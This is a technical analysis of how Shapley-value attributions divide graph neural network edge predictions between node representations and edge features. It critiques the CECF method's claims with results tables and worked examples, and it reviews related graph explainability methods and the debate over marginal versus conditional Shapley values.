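| | ChebNet | 0.0013 → 0.0146 | 0.0436 → 0.0272 | 0.384 → 0.326 | 0.751 → 0.795 |
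| Bitcoin-alpha, 4 classes | GCN | 0.0223 → 0.0423 | 0.0409 → 0.0052 | 0.573 → 0.614 | 0.514 → 0.537 |
| | GAT | 0.0160 → 0.1487 | 0.0463 → 0.0715 | 0.390 → 0.548 | 0.524 → 0.538 |
| | ChebNet | 0.0322 → 0.0844 | 0.0396 → 0.0267 | 0.501 → 0.448 | 0.528 → 0.526 |
| NID | GCN | 0.0576 → 0.0925 | 1.0634 → 0.0265 | 0.911 → 0.963 | 0.523 → 0.523 |
| | GAT | 0.0540 → 0.0443 | 0.6334 → 0.0608 | 0.832 → 0.939 | 0.495 → 0.521 |
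| | ChebNet | 0.0611 → 0.0404 | 0.8354 → 0.0301 | 0.901 → 0.941 | 0.527 → 0.527 |
| MAG | GCN | 0.0006 → 0.0676 | 0.0612 → 0.0989 | 0.156 → 0.324 | 0.797 → 0.694 |
| | GAT | 0.0002 → 0.0567 | 0.0422 → 0.0511 | 0.130 → 0.324 | 0.795 → 0.732 |
| | ChebNet | 0.0005 → 0.0789 | 0.0550 → 0.1116 | 0.078 → 0.165 | 0.801 → 0.722 |

### Did the network model rely too much on edge features?

Feng and colleagues base their main claim on the results for NID with GCN. With CECF, the edge score fell from 1.0634 to 0.0265 and the node score rose from 0.0576 to 0.0925. They write that CECF "curtails an over-reliance on edge features" and learns a more balanced and effective representation.

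The accuracy figures don't support the word "effective". Balanced accuracy was 0.523 both with and without CECF. Macro-F1, an average across classes that also penalises false alarms, fell from 0.510 to 0.507 with CECF. The edge score fell to a fortieth of its original value, but the model classified flows about as well as before. If the original model relied too much on edge features, we would expect it to make errors somewhere, perhaps on traffic from another network, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that.

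The rise in the node score is also specific to GCN. With GAT and ChebNet, CECF lowered both scores on NID.

The MAG results show why balance between node and edge scores is a poor measure of a model's quality. Adding CECF reduced the ratio of the GCN model's edge score to its node score from about 100 to 1.5, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.797 to 0.694. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to the weak relationship between nodes and edges in MAG, but even if they are right, the model became less accurate as it became more balanced.

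As further evidence that CECF improves representations, Feng and colleagues examined 125 Bitcoin-alpha test edges that GCN had misclassified and CECF got right. The node representations were closer to the average for the correct class in 58 of these cases without CECF and in 77 with it. For the edge embeddings, the count rose from 71 to 81. But they chose only cases that CECF had corrected, so some improvement was to be expected. A fairer test would also include the edges that GCN got right and CECF got wrong.

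### The new head could explain some of the changes

CECF changes both the training objective and the prediction head, so we can't tell from a before-and-after comparison which of them changed the Shapley scores. The head alone could plausibly lower the edge score. In the simplest form of cross-attention, the output is a weighted average of the node values, and the edge features affect only the weights. If the two node values are 3 and 5, the output lies between 3 and 5 whatever the edge features are. An ordinary head doesn't have this limit because it can add a contribution from the edge features directly. Feng and colleagues don't specify whether their head can do this too. On MAG, the edge scores rose with the new head, so it doesn't suppress them in every case.

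They did train a version with the new head and without the adversarial term L_rep, but they reported only its accuracy. These are the balanced accuracies with GCN:

| Task | Ordinary model | New head only | Full CECF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-alpha, 2 classes | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.866 |
| Reddit | 0.744 | 0.559 | 0.772 |
| NID | 0.523 | 0.513 | 0.523 |
| MAG | 0.797 | 0.670 | 0.694 |

On MAG, the new head accounts for the whole drop in accuracy, and the adversarial term recovers a little of it. This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' explanation that causal modelling harms performance when nodes and edges are only weakly related. In support, they cite a second experiment, in which they replaced the adversarial term with a direct penalty on statistical dependence between nodes and edges, and accuracy on MAG again fell, to 0.665. But accuracy was already 0.670 with the new head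 and neither the adversarial term nor the penalty.

Shapley scores for the version with only the new head would show how much of the change on NID came from the training objective. They would need to come from several training runs, because accuracy seems to vary considerably between runs. Feng and colleagues tested this version twice, once by removing the adversarial term and once by setting γ to 0, which should be equivalent. Yet balanced accuracy was 0.559 and 0.500 on Reddit, and 0.670 and 0.574 on MAG.

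### Totals can reverse the ranking

If the published scores are averages per input, multiplying each category's score by its number of inputs gives that category's total. The study does not report the totals below, which are recalculated from its scores.

| Model | Node total | Edge total | Higher average | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-alpha (2 classes), GCN | 1.3 | 7.6 | Edge | Edge |
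| Bitcoin-alpha (2 classes), GCN with CECF | 6.1 | 9.8 | Node | Edge |
| NID, GCN, 8 edge features | 29.5 | 8.5 | Edge | Node |
| NID, GCN with CECF, 8 edge features | 47.4 | 0.2 | Node | Node |
| NID, GCN, 384 edge numbers | 29.5 | 408 | Edge | Edge |
| NID, GCN with CECF, 384 edge numbers | 47.4 | 10.2 | Node | Node |

On Bitcoin-alpha with CECF, a number in the node representations matters almost twice as much on average as an edge feature (0.0480 against 0.0254). But there are three times as many edge features, so their total is higher.

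On NID, the totals could reverse the claim about balance. With 8 edge features, the node representations account for 78 per cent of the combined total before CECF and 99.6 per cent after it. By this measure, the original model already relied more on the node representations than on the edge features, and CECF increased the imbalance.

However, the number of edge inputs on NID is uncertain. Feng and colleagues list 8 edge features but give the cross-attention input size as 384 + 2 × 256, and for every other dataset the first number equals the number of edge features. The 384 could be a misprint, or a network may expand the 8 features to 384 numbers before the attention step. *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2021) also counts eight features in NF-ToN-IoT, so 8 is almost certainly right for the raw data. If Feng and colleagues instead computed Shapley values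 for the 384 expanded numbers, the original model relied more on edge features by either measure.

Ranking the two categories by average instead of total changes their order in eight of the 42 models if NID has 8 edge inputs, and in four if it has 384.

### Scores too large for any probability

The average attribution of a single input can't exceed 1 when the output is one class's probability, so the edge score of 1.0634 on NID probably comes from a different output or a different calculation. Feng and colleagues may have added up the absolute attributions for all nine classes. The limit would then be 2, because the total absolute difference between two sets of class probabilities is never more than 2.

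That can't explain the scores on the protein data, HSPPI, where CECF's node score is 2,200 with GAT and 35,230 with ChebNet. Attributions for a probability could add up to at most 256, even if these scores were totals over all 256 node numbers. Feng and colleagues most likely explained logits, which have no upper limit, though a numerical fault is also possible. If 35,230 is an average per number, the node total is about 9 million. A few extreme edges could account for most of that total, but the study gives no measure of spread.

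CECF's training objective may also encourage very large node representations. The graph network can increase the helper network's error by making these representations larger, because the helper's predictions can then overshoot by more. A fully trained helper could limit its error by always predicting the average edge features, but CECF updates the helper only once per batch, so it may adapt too slowly to changes in the graph network. If the representations kept growing, the node attributions for a logit could grow with them. Feng and colleagues could check this by reporting the typical length of the node vectors with and without CECF.

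The ordinary models have the opposite problem on HSPPI, where their Shapley scores are almost all zero because they learned almost nothing. GCN and ChebNet had a balanced accuracy of 0.500 and a macro-F1 of 0.432, which is exactly what a model gets by always choosing the larger class, which contains 76.1 per cent of the edges. When a model's output hardly changes, Shapley values have hardly anything to divide. We therefore can't use the zeros to judge whether nodes or edges are more useful for classifying protein interactions. Cheng and colleagues' own GCN scored 0.655 on this dataset, so a model can learn something from it.

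### Comparing models with different output scales

Logit attributions grow with the logits, so a category's score can rise even if the model relies on that category no more than before. On MAG with GCN, the edge score rose from 0.0612 to 0.0989. Suppose the output differed from its background value by an average of 5 in the ordinary model and 8 in the CECF model. Dividing each edge score by the corresponding difference gives about 0.012 for both models. The edge features would then be equally important relative to the output, and the larger scale would explain the whole rise. Feng and colleagues don't report the size of the outputs, so we can't tell whether this happened.

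Explaining probabilities would put both models on a common scale from 0 to 1, but it could also change the result. Kumar and Chandran found disagreements between explanations of the log-odds and of the probability, and these also affect feature importance averaged over a whole dataset.

The ratio between the two categories is safer to compare, because multiplying all of a model's logits by the same number leaves it unchanged. On NID, the ratio of the edge score to the node score fell with all three networks:

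| Network | Ordinary model | With CECF |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 18.5 | 0.29 |
| GAT | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| ChebNet | 13.7 | 0.75 |

So a change in scale can't explain the shift towards the node representations on NID. Using totals instead of averages wouldn't change the direction of the shift, as long as the number of inputs stayed the same. The new head could still be a cause. There are no error bars, but the three networks agree, so the shift is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run.

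### CECF usually increased the correlation

The correlation between node representations and edge features, measured by CCA, rose in 16 of the 21 comparisons, although we might expect it to fall because CECF trains the representations to be less predictive of the edge features. With GCN, it rose from 0.911 to 0.963 on NID and doubled on MAG. All five decreases were with ChebNet.

The results undermine the claim that CECF mitigates the dependence between nodes and edges, but they don't prove that the adversarial training failed, because CCA and the helper network measure different things. CCA ignores the scale of the values it compares. If the graph network shrank the part of a representation that predicts the byte count, the helper might take longer to learn from it, but the correlation would stay the same. The new head could also have raised the correlation. A more direct test would be to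 freeze the finished node representations, train a new network to predict the edge features from them, and compare its error with and without CECF.

Feng and colleagues suggest using CCA to decide when to apply CECF. They consider a dataset a prime candidate if its CCA on a simple graph network is above 0.5. Their results don't support this threshold. CECF improved balanced accuracy in four of the nine comparisons where the ordinary model's CCA was above 0.5, and in eight of the 12 where it was lower. The largest gain was on Reddit with GAT, where CCA was 0.410.

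A high correlation can also come from how a dataset was built. Cheng and colleagues created the edge features in Epinions by joining text embeddings of the two users' reviews. These features describe the nodes, so a CCA above 0.8 with GCN and ChebNet isn't surprising. A high "edge" score on Epinions could therefore reflect information about the users rather than the connection between them. CECF reduced accuracy on this dataset with all three networks.

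### The clearest result

The comparison is most convincing for the ordinary models on MAG. With GCN, the edge score is 0.0612 and the node score is 0.0006, a ratio of about 100 even after allowing for rounding. Both categories have 256 numbers, so averages and totals give the same ratio. Both scores come from the same model, so its output scale doesn't affect the ratio. The ratio is about 110 for ChebNet and about 200 for GAT, the other two networks.

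Sampling noise in the Shapley estimates is unlikely to have created such a large gap, because it tends to bring the two averages closer together. The axes of the node representations are arbitrary, and choosing different axes could change the node score, but typically by at most about twentyfold for a linear head with this many inputs.

The result also makes sense given the data. An edge in MAG is a paper, its features record the words in the abstract, and the model predicts the paper's field of study. The abstract often reveals the field, so the model plausibly needed little information about who the authors were.

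## Should the explanation stop at the node representations or go back to the raw graph?

Feng and colleagues' node scores credit the vectors z_i and z_j, which a graph network computed before the prediction head ran. To calculate these scores, an analyst replaces the head's inputs and leaves the graph network unchanged. The scores therefore explain how the head used the vectors, but not where the values in them came from. Golgoon, Franks and colleagues (2024) point out in *MBEXPLAINER* that this freezes the graph part of the model, so the explanation misses interactions between parts of the graph and the other inputs.

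Message passing can mix the pattern of connections and the features of surrounding edges into a node representation, so a high node score may not reflect any property of the nodes themselves.

### One prediction with two opposite answers

Suppose address i has three flows, with byte counts of 6, 3 and 0 on a scale where 0 is the average. The first flow goes to address j, which has no other traffic. The graph network sets each address's representation to the average byte count of its flows, so z_i = 3 and z_j = 6. The head adds the two, which gives the flow from i to j a score of 9.

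With a baseline of zeros, a head-level explanation gives the nodes 9 and the edge features 0, because this head doesn't take edge features. An explanation that goes back to the byte counts instead gives 8 to the flow's own count (6/3 = 2 through z_i and 6 through z_j), 1 to the second flow's and 0 to the third's. The addresses have no features of their own, so the edge features now get all 9, although the model is the same.

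E-GraphSAGE gives every address the same starting vector, averages the messages that reach each address, and classifies a flow from its two node representations alone. *Anomal-E* (Caville, Lo and colleagues, 2022) uses it in an intrusion detector that learns without labels. Comparing Shapley values at the classifier's input would always give the node representations 100 per cent of the credit, but any difference between two node representations must come from flow features and from the connections that determine which flows go into which average.

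Averaging also limits what the connections can contribute. If every flow in the network had the same features, an address with one flow and an address with 1,000 would get the same representation, because an average of identical messages, unlike a sum, doesn't depend on how many there are. All flows from one address to another also get the same vector in this design, so a flow's own byte count matters only as one of the many values averaged for each address.

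Caville and colleagues train the network by shuffling the flow features among the flows while keeping the connections in place. The network learns to produce vectors for the original graph that a second network can distinguish from those for the shuffled graph. The two graphs have the same connections and the same set of feature values, and differ only in which flow has which features. This makes it hard to say how much of a representation comes from features and how much from structure.

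With no attacks in the training data, the best macro-F1 on a dataset of 96 per cent benign flows was 71.3 per cent with raw flow features and 88.5 per cent with the learned vectors. Node features can't explain the gain. It could come from the surrounding flows or from the way the network transforms the features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Deleting an edge or blanking its features

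An analyst who goes back to the graph has to decide what it means for an edge to be absent. Blanking replaces its features with reference values but keeps the connection, so a message still passes along it. Deleting removes the connection and the message. In the example, the two operations give opposite results for address i's other flows:

| Flow | Byte count | Score after blanking | Score after deleting |
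|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 9 | 10.5 |

The original score is 9. Blanking the second flow lowers it by 1, but deleting that flow changes nothing because the other two also average 3. Blanking the third flow changes nothing because its byte count is already average, but deleting it raises z_i from 3 to 4.5. The two methods show what the model would predict if the exchange had been ordinary (blanking) or had never happened (deleting).

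If an analyst blanks the hundreds of flows from an address that is scanning a network, the model's input still shows that the address contacted hundreds of machines. The connections also stay in place when every player is absent, so v(∅) includes any effect they have on their own, and no player gets credit for it. Deleting the flows instead gives the connections credit, but it can produce graphs unlike any in the training data. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) uses blanking partly because graph networks perform poorly on isolated fragments.

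Some heads receive S_ij both directly and through the node representations. If the head in the example also added the flow's own byte count, the score would be 15, and a head-level explanation would give 9 to the nodes and 6 to the edge. Blanking the byte count in the flow record, before message passing, would lower the score by 14. The head-level edge score of 6 leaves out the other 8, which arrives through z_i and z_j.

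### Early Shapley methods for graphs

The first Shapley methods for graph networks mostly explained predictions about nodes and relied on deletion. In *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021), the players are the explained node's features and every other node in the graph. An absent feature takes its average value in the dataset, and an absent node loses its connections. Losing those connections could cut off a distant node that is still present, so the method restores one shortest path to it and gives the nodes along that path average features.

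Duval and Malliaros tested whether the method could find patterns known to determine the labels, and it beat the leading alternatives on all but one task. They also added meaningless features to two networks of scientific papers, and almost none appeared among the top features in the explanations. These tests check how the method ranks individual players, but not whether it divides the credit correctly between features and nodes.

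That division depends on a shortcut that saves time by measuring the features' contributions with every other node absent, and the nodes' contributions with every feature present. Suppose the output is 0.2 with neither, 0.3 with the features alone, 0.4 with the other nodes alone and 0.9 with both. The shortcut gives the features 0.1 and the nodes 0.6, whereas group Shapley values would be 0.3 and 0.4. The shortcut always adds the features first, so it assigns the whole joint effect of features and nodes to the nodes. Duval and Malliaros report that explanations with and without the shortcut were identical in their tests, but the totals can match only if the joint effect is close to zero.

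Akkas (2024), in *GNNShap*, treated edges as the players and deleted the absent ones. In Cora, a citation network of papers, a two-step neighbourhood contained 159 edges on average. Deleting the ten edges GNNShap ranked most important changed the probability of the predicted class by 0.206 on average, compared with 0.178 for edges chosen by GraphSVX. GNNShap took 6.7 seconds to explain 100 papers, and GraphSVX took 908. The accuracy comparison somewhat favours GNNShap, because GraphSVX scores nodes and Akkas had to average the scores of each edge's two ends.

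Citations in Cora have no measured properties, so an "edge" score here measures the contribution of the connection's existence. It can't be compared with a score for S_ij, which measures the contribution of the connection's measured properties.

### Exact values when the model has limited reach

The newer methods reduce the number of coalitions by using the structure of the graph. In GraphSHAP-IQ, by Muschalik and colleagues, the players are nodes. An absent node keeps its connections but takes the graph's average features. The model predicts a property of the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

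Blanking a node more than L steps away doesn't change a representation built in L rounds of message passing, so the distant node can't be part of any interaction within that representation. If the model then adds or averages the representations and applies a linear output layer, the prediction contains only interactions among nodes within a single L-step neighbourhood. The analyst can then compute exact Shapley values using only the coalitions that fit inside one such neighbourhood.

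For example, in a chain of 30 nodes with one round of message passing, each neighbourhood has at most three nodes, so only 116 of the more than one billion possible coalitions fit inside a single neighbourhood. Real molecules have rings and branches, so the saving is smaller. For a molecule with 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 runs of the model.

The same reasoning applies to an edge prediction, although Muschalik and colleagues didn't extend it to one. Suppose 12 nodes can affect z_i and 15 others can affect z_j. With a linear head, 36,863 coalitions would be enough. A head with nonlinear layers can create interactions between the two neighbourhoods, which raises the number to 2^27, or about 134 million. Muschalik and colleagues found interactions that reached beyond the neighbourhoods when they replaced a linear output layer with a small neural network. In a computer network,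 a server with 100 neighbours would rule out exact computation even with a linear head.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) doesn't need a linear output layer. It also treats nodes as the players and gives absent nodes average features. Like KernelSHAP, it fits a simpler function to a sample of coalitions. This function has one small table of numbers per node, and two tables are linked wherever the graph has an edge between their nodes. The function's Shapley values can be computed exactly. The size of the links limits how strongly distant parts of the graph can interact, so the method works best when most interactions are local.

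On molecules small enough to compute exact values from every coalition, the estimates had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to those values with as few as 50 runs of the model. Testing every coalition takes 1,048,576 runs for a molecule with 20 atoms. Cosine similarity compares the relative sizes and signs of the attributions but ignores their overall scale, so estimates exactly double the true values would still score 1. The result therefore gives more reason to trust the ratio of two categories within one prediction than a comparison of the size of a category's score between two models.

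Fewer runs did not always save time, because fitting the function is slow. In one test on 20 small molecules, the first set of results took 198 seconds with TN-SHAP-G and 12 seconds with GraphSHAP-IQ. TN-SHAP-G was faster overall at 50 repeated queries about the same molecule. Comparing nodes and edges usually requires one explanation for each of many flows, so it would benefit little from faster repeated queries.

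As tested, neither method treats edge features as players. Heidari and Rabusseau note that theirs could be extended to edges by changing what the analyst masks.

### Dividing one prediction between several sources

Golgoon and colleagues studied models that combine graph embeddings with tabular features, much as an edge classifier combines z_i and z_j with S_ij. They trained a graph network to produce an eight-number embedding of each compound in a dataset of 188 chemical compounds. They then added seven counts of atom types and trained a second model, made of decision trees, on all 15 numbers.

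Golgoon and colleagues' method, MBExplainer, traces the embedding back to the nodes and node features that produced it. It searches for a small set of nodes, node features and tabular features that together explain the prediction, and scores each part with a separate Shapley calculation. It sets absent tabular features to their average value and absent nodes and node features to zero, which is also an average because the researchers had rescaled the node features.

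In one example, the two node features it selected were the compound's two atom types, whereas the two tabular features were counts of atom types that the compound didn't contain. A zero count can still be informative when the baseline is the average count.

MBExplainer's scores are useful for choosing what to show a reader, but they don't divide the prediction between the graph and the tabular features. Suppose the output rises by 1 only if both are present. The calculation for the tabular features keeps the selected part of the graph present, so their score is the full 1. The calculation for the graph keeps the tabular features present, so its score is also 1. The two scores add up to 2, twice the change in the output. The analyst also chooses how much weight each score gets in the total. Comparing nodes with edge features requires including both in the same calculation.

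Sadric and Schäfer (2026), in *Toward Explainable GNN-Based Dynamic Stability Assessment via Joint Feature Attribution*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, propose a single calculation of this kind for power grids. Their model predicts how the failure of one transmission line would affect the stability of the grid. The nodes are buses, the points where lines meet, with features such as power and voltage. The edges are lines, with features such as resistance and reactance. There is also a feature for the grid as a whole, such as the imbalance between supply and demand. For the failure of the line between buses i and j, they write

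y_ij − y_base = (A_xi + A_xj) + A_eij + (A_N + A_EN) + A_u

The first bracket is the contribution of the two buses at the ends of the line, and A_eij is the line's own contribution. A_N and A_EN cover all the other buses and lines, and A_u covers the grid as a whole. In the byte-count example, this split would give 0 to the two addresses, 8 to the flow itself and 1 to the surrounding flows. A single "edge" category would not distinguish the explained edge from the edges around it.

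The attributions are integrated gradients, not Shapley values, summed within each group. The main result is a proof that the groups' shares add up to y_ij − y_base. Additivity is necessary but a weak test, because giving the whole difference to one bus would also satisfy it. Sadric and Schäfer present no measured attributions and list checking the shares against grid simulations as future work.

Sadric and Schäfer's baseline could also cause a problem. It is the calculated state of the grid before the failure, but a line's resistance and reactance don't normally depend on that state. If these features have the same values in the baseline as in the input, integrated gradients multiplies their average gradients by a change of zero, and the lines get no credit even if the model relied on them heavily. Sadric and Schäfer don't specify baseline values for the line features. An analyst comparing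 buses with lines would need a baseline in which the features of both can differ from the input.

### Tracing an embedding back to traffic features

Another option is to explain the embedding instead of the prediction. Feito-Casares, Melgarejo-Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows*, trained a graph network on traffic from 105 household devices such as cameras and sensors. The network computes an embedding for each flow from the sum of its two node representations and its 98 features. It then reduces the embedding to a point on a two-dimensional map, where flows of the same kind should appear close together.

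The players are the input features, and the Shapley values divide one coordinate of the point on the map among them. Absent features take values from the training data. For denial-of-service attacks, whether the flow went to a port used for looking up domain names most influenced the horizontal position (0.32), followed by the number of packets (−0.28). Traffic from the Mirai botnet gradually moved into the map's denial-of-service region, and Feito-Casares and colleagues used the attributions to help identify packet-size variation as one of the features the two kinds of traffic shared.

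Such attributions explain a flow's position on the map but not why the model classifies it as an attack, since a feature could move the point a long way without taking it into another class's region. The directions of the map's axes are also arbitrary, like those of a node representation, so rotating the map would change the attributions.

Feito-Casares and colleagues list 32 leading influences, all of them flow (edge) features. This isn't good evidence that edges matter more than nodes, because it is unclear whether the device (node) features were players in the same Shapley calculation. The 17 device features are also summaries of traffic, such as the total bytes a device has sent, so the nodes in this dataset contain information from the edges even before message passing begins.

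The sampling formula averages an input's effect over random sets of present and absent features, so the result depends on how the analyst draws those sets. If each feature is present with probability one half, every set counts equally, and the result is the Banzhaf value, a different measure from game theory, instead of the Shapley value. For the product of three inputs that all equal 1, with a baseline of zeros, each input would get 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the shares would add up to only 3/4 of the output. Feito-Casares and colleagues don't state which probabilities they used.

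### Choosing a level

The right level depends on what the analyst plans to do with the answer.

| Players | What absence means | What the attributions measure |
|---|---|---|
| z_i, z_j and S_ij | The head receives substitute values | How the head uses the vectors it is given |
| Node features | Substitute values before message passing | How much the recorded facts about nodes matter |
| Features of the explained edge | Substitute values before message passing and in the head | How much the measurements of this connection matter by every route |
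| Features of surrounding edges | Substitute values before message passing | How much the measurements of nearby connections matter |
| Edges | Deletion | How much it matters which nodes are connected |

A team that wants to know whether its classifier could run without a graph network can start with the head, because removing the graph network would remove z_i and z_j as a whole. But a team deciding which fields its routers should record needs to go back to the flow records. In the byte-count example, the head-level score for edge features is zero, yet the model would have no information to base its predictions on if the routers stopped recording bytes.

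Going back to the raw graph takes more computation, because every coalition requires a new round of message passing and there are many more possible players. If the two addresses have 1,000 flows each, including the one between them, a single round uses 1,999 flows. With eight features per flow, that makes 15,992 players. The analyst could again make each category one player: the explained flow's features, the surrounding flows' features and the node features. With 100 background samples, explaining 1,000 flows would then take 800,000 runs of the full model, each limited to the part of the graph that can affect the flow.

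## What can average absolute attributions not show?

An average absolute attribution measures how far, on average, an input moved one model's output from its reference value across one set of predictions, under the chosen value function. It does not show how useful the input is or whether the input causes the outcome.

An input's average absolute attribution combines how strongly the model responds to the input with how much the input varies in the data. In a linear model, with the marginal value function, it equals the absolute value of the input's weight multiplied by the input's average distance from its mean. Suppose one flag in a flow record has a weight of 10 but is on in only 1 per cent of flows, while another has a weight of 0.5 and is on in half of them. Their scores are about 0.20 and 0.25, so the common flag ranks higher, although switching the rare one changes the output 20 times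 as much.

Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, calls an input's weight its "importance" and how far it moves the output from a reference its "influence". In a student's average grade, a course's importance is its number of credits. Its influence depends on how the student's mark compares with a reference group's, so a course in which the student has an average mark has zero influence, however many credits it carries. Främling therefore questions using average absolute Shapley values to measure importance. Främling instead proposes varying one input over its whole range while holding the others fixed, then dividing the resulting range of outputs by the full range the model can produce.

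That measure would rank the rare flag first. However, it depends on extreme values, where the model may behave erratically, and Främling leaves such models for later research. The entries of a node representation also have no natural range to vary them over. The average absolute attribution is easier to define for nodes and edges, but it describes typical traffic and can miss inputs that rarely change.

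### An input can move predictions the wrong way

If the analyst explains a probability or a logit, average absolute attributions can't show whether an input helps the model predict correctly, because the calculation doesn't use the true labels. Shuffling the test labels would leave every attribution unchanged, even though the model's measured accuracy would fall sharply.

Average absolute attributions do not show whether an input makes predictions more accurate. Suppose a model adds an edge input e to 1.5 times a node input n, and predicts an attack if the total is positive. Each input is 1 or −1, with an average of zero. On a new network, e always matches the true class, while n matches it only half the time. Because n has the larger weight, it determines every prediction, and the model is right half the time. The average absolute attributions are 1.5 for the node input and 1 for the edge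 input. The node input accounts for 60 per cent of the total, but deleting it would raise accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent.

This could happen if a model had learned to recognise the few machines that launched the attacks in its training data. Testing it on data from the same network would not reveal the problem, and the attributions would look much the same on both networks.

In an accurate model, large movements in the output as a whole must mostly be in the right direction, but the movements attributed to each category need not be. If the model computes 3e + n, the edge input e decides every prediction and the accuracy is 100 per cent. The node input n still gets a quarter of the total attribution, although it contributes nothing to the accuracy.

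Feng and colleagues' phrase "over-reliance on edge features" is a claim about usefulness, so average absolute attributions can't support it alone. To test it, an analyst also needs the labels, either to explain the model's loss instead of its output or to measure accuracy with and without a category of features.

### Equal averages can come from opposite patterns

Dropping the signs and averaging over all flows can make a lopsided model look balanced. Suppose half the flows in a sample are flooding attacks, half are password guessing, and the attributions for the probability of an attack are:

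| Type of flow | Nodes | Edge features |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Password guessing | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average absolute value | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two averages are equal, but for each flow one source matters four times as much as the other. The averages also do not show that the edge features make flooding look more benign. An average of 0.05 could mean an absolute attribution of 0.05 for every flow, or 1 for one flow in twenty and 0 for the rest.

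The analyst can easily remedy this limit by reporting each category's signed attribution by class, with its spread, which takes no further runs of the model. But single averages are common in published research. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten scientific studies that used them. One compared five groups of features that might affect access to safe drinking water. Another, which predicted alcohol misuse from brain images, treated a feature as significant if its score was at least twice the average. A cut-off like that could exclude a feature that matters greatly for a few people.

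### When an edge feature copies a node number

Correlation between the categories causes a deeper problem, because the right answer isn't obvious. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a simple case. Two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the first and ignores the second.

Suppose a model reads an edge feature s but not a node number z, and the two are always equal. The average output is 1/2, and the output is 1 when both inputs are 1, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 1/2 between the inputs. The marginal version gives all of it to s. The conditional version gives 1/4 to each input, because knowing that either one is 1 is enough to raise the expected output by the full 1/2.

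Now let the model read both, with the output a × z + (1 − a) × s. As long as the two inputs stay equal, every value of a gives identical predictions. The attributions when both are 1 are:

| a | Node, marginal | Edge, marginal | Node, conditional | Edge, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

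No test on data like these can distinguish the four models, yet their marginal scores range from 100% edge to 100% node. The value of a depends on details of training. For instance, a penalty on the squares of the weights is smallest at a = 0.5, whereas a penalty on their absolute sizes is the same for every a from 0 to 1.

This offers another possible reading of Feng and colleagues' main result. On their computer network data, the node representations and edge features were very closely correlated, and CECF sharply cut the GCN model's edge score without changing its balanced accuracy. Training could have produced the same result by raising a, so that the model got from the nodes the information it had previously got from the edge features. This is only a hypothesis, because closely correlated inputs aren't exact copies, and two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions.

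The marginal scores still reflect a real difference between the models, which appears when s and z no longer match. If an attacker alters a flow so that s is 0 while z remains 1, the model with a = 0 outputs 0 and the model with a = 1 outputs 1. An analyst worried about forged flow statistics would want to know which model is in use.

The choice of version can matter even when the inputs are correlated rather than exact copies. Suppose a model outputs s alone, where s and z are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ. The conditional attributions are ½ρz for the node and s − ½ρz for the edge. At a correlation of 0.9, the edge's average absolute attribution is only 1.4 times the node's, even though the model ignores the node.

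### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued over whether the marginal or the conditional version is right since at least 2019. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, object that KernelSHAP assumes independent inputs and gives worse explanations when inputs are correlated. They developed ways to estimate the conditional version instead, for example by assuming that the inputs are jointly normal. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, a 2021 conference paper, adds that the marginal version combines parts of different cases into inputs that generally lie far from any real data. But it acknowledges that the conditional distribution isn't directly available in practice, so the analyst has to model it.

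Janzing and colleagues argue instead for the marginal version. They treat an explanation as a hypothetical experiment on the model, not on the network traffic, in which someone sets a few inputs by hand and leaves the rest alone. Setting the byte count by hand gives no information about the packet count, so the packet count should keep its ordinary distribution.

They also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of people's movements. The marginal estimates had smaller errors, but the correct attribution was defined as the weight times the input's distance from its mean, which is exactly what the marginal version computes for a linear model. The experiment confirms that the two definitions differ, but gives no independent reason to prefer one.

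Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that using Shapley values for feature importance leads to mathematical problems, and that the available solutions create further complications, such as a need for causal reasoning.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that having two versions is not a fatal flaw, because they suit different purposes: the marginal version is true to the model and the conditional version is true to the data. In one demonstration, they predicted death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using a linear model whose four inputs included waist measurement but not body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional version gave it some and reduced the credit for the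 other inputs, because body mass index is correlated with them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the conditional version could therefore reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its designers had left out.

A second test used loan applications. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average value. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. Again, this follows from the arithmetic, as they partly explain. In a logistic regression, replacing an input with its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal attribution. The result does show that the marginal version is useful for telling applicants which inputs would change this bank's decision.

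In the third test, the conditional version did better. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by average absolute conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal value, because the conditional version gave some credit to genes the lasso had dropped.

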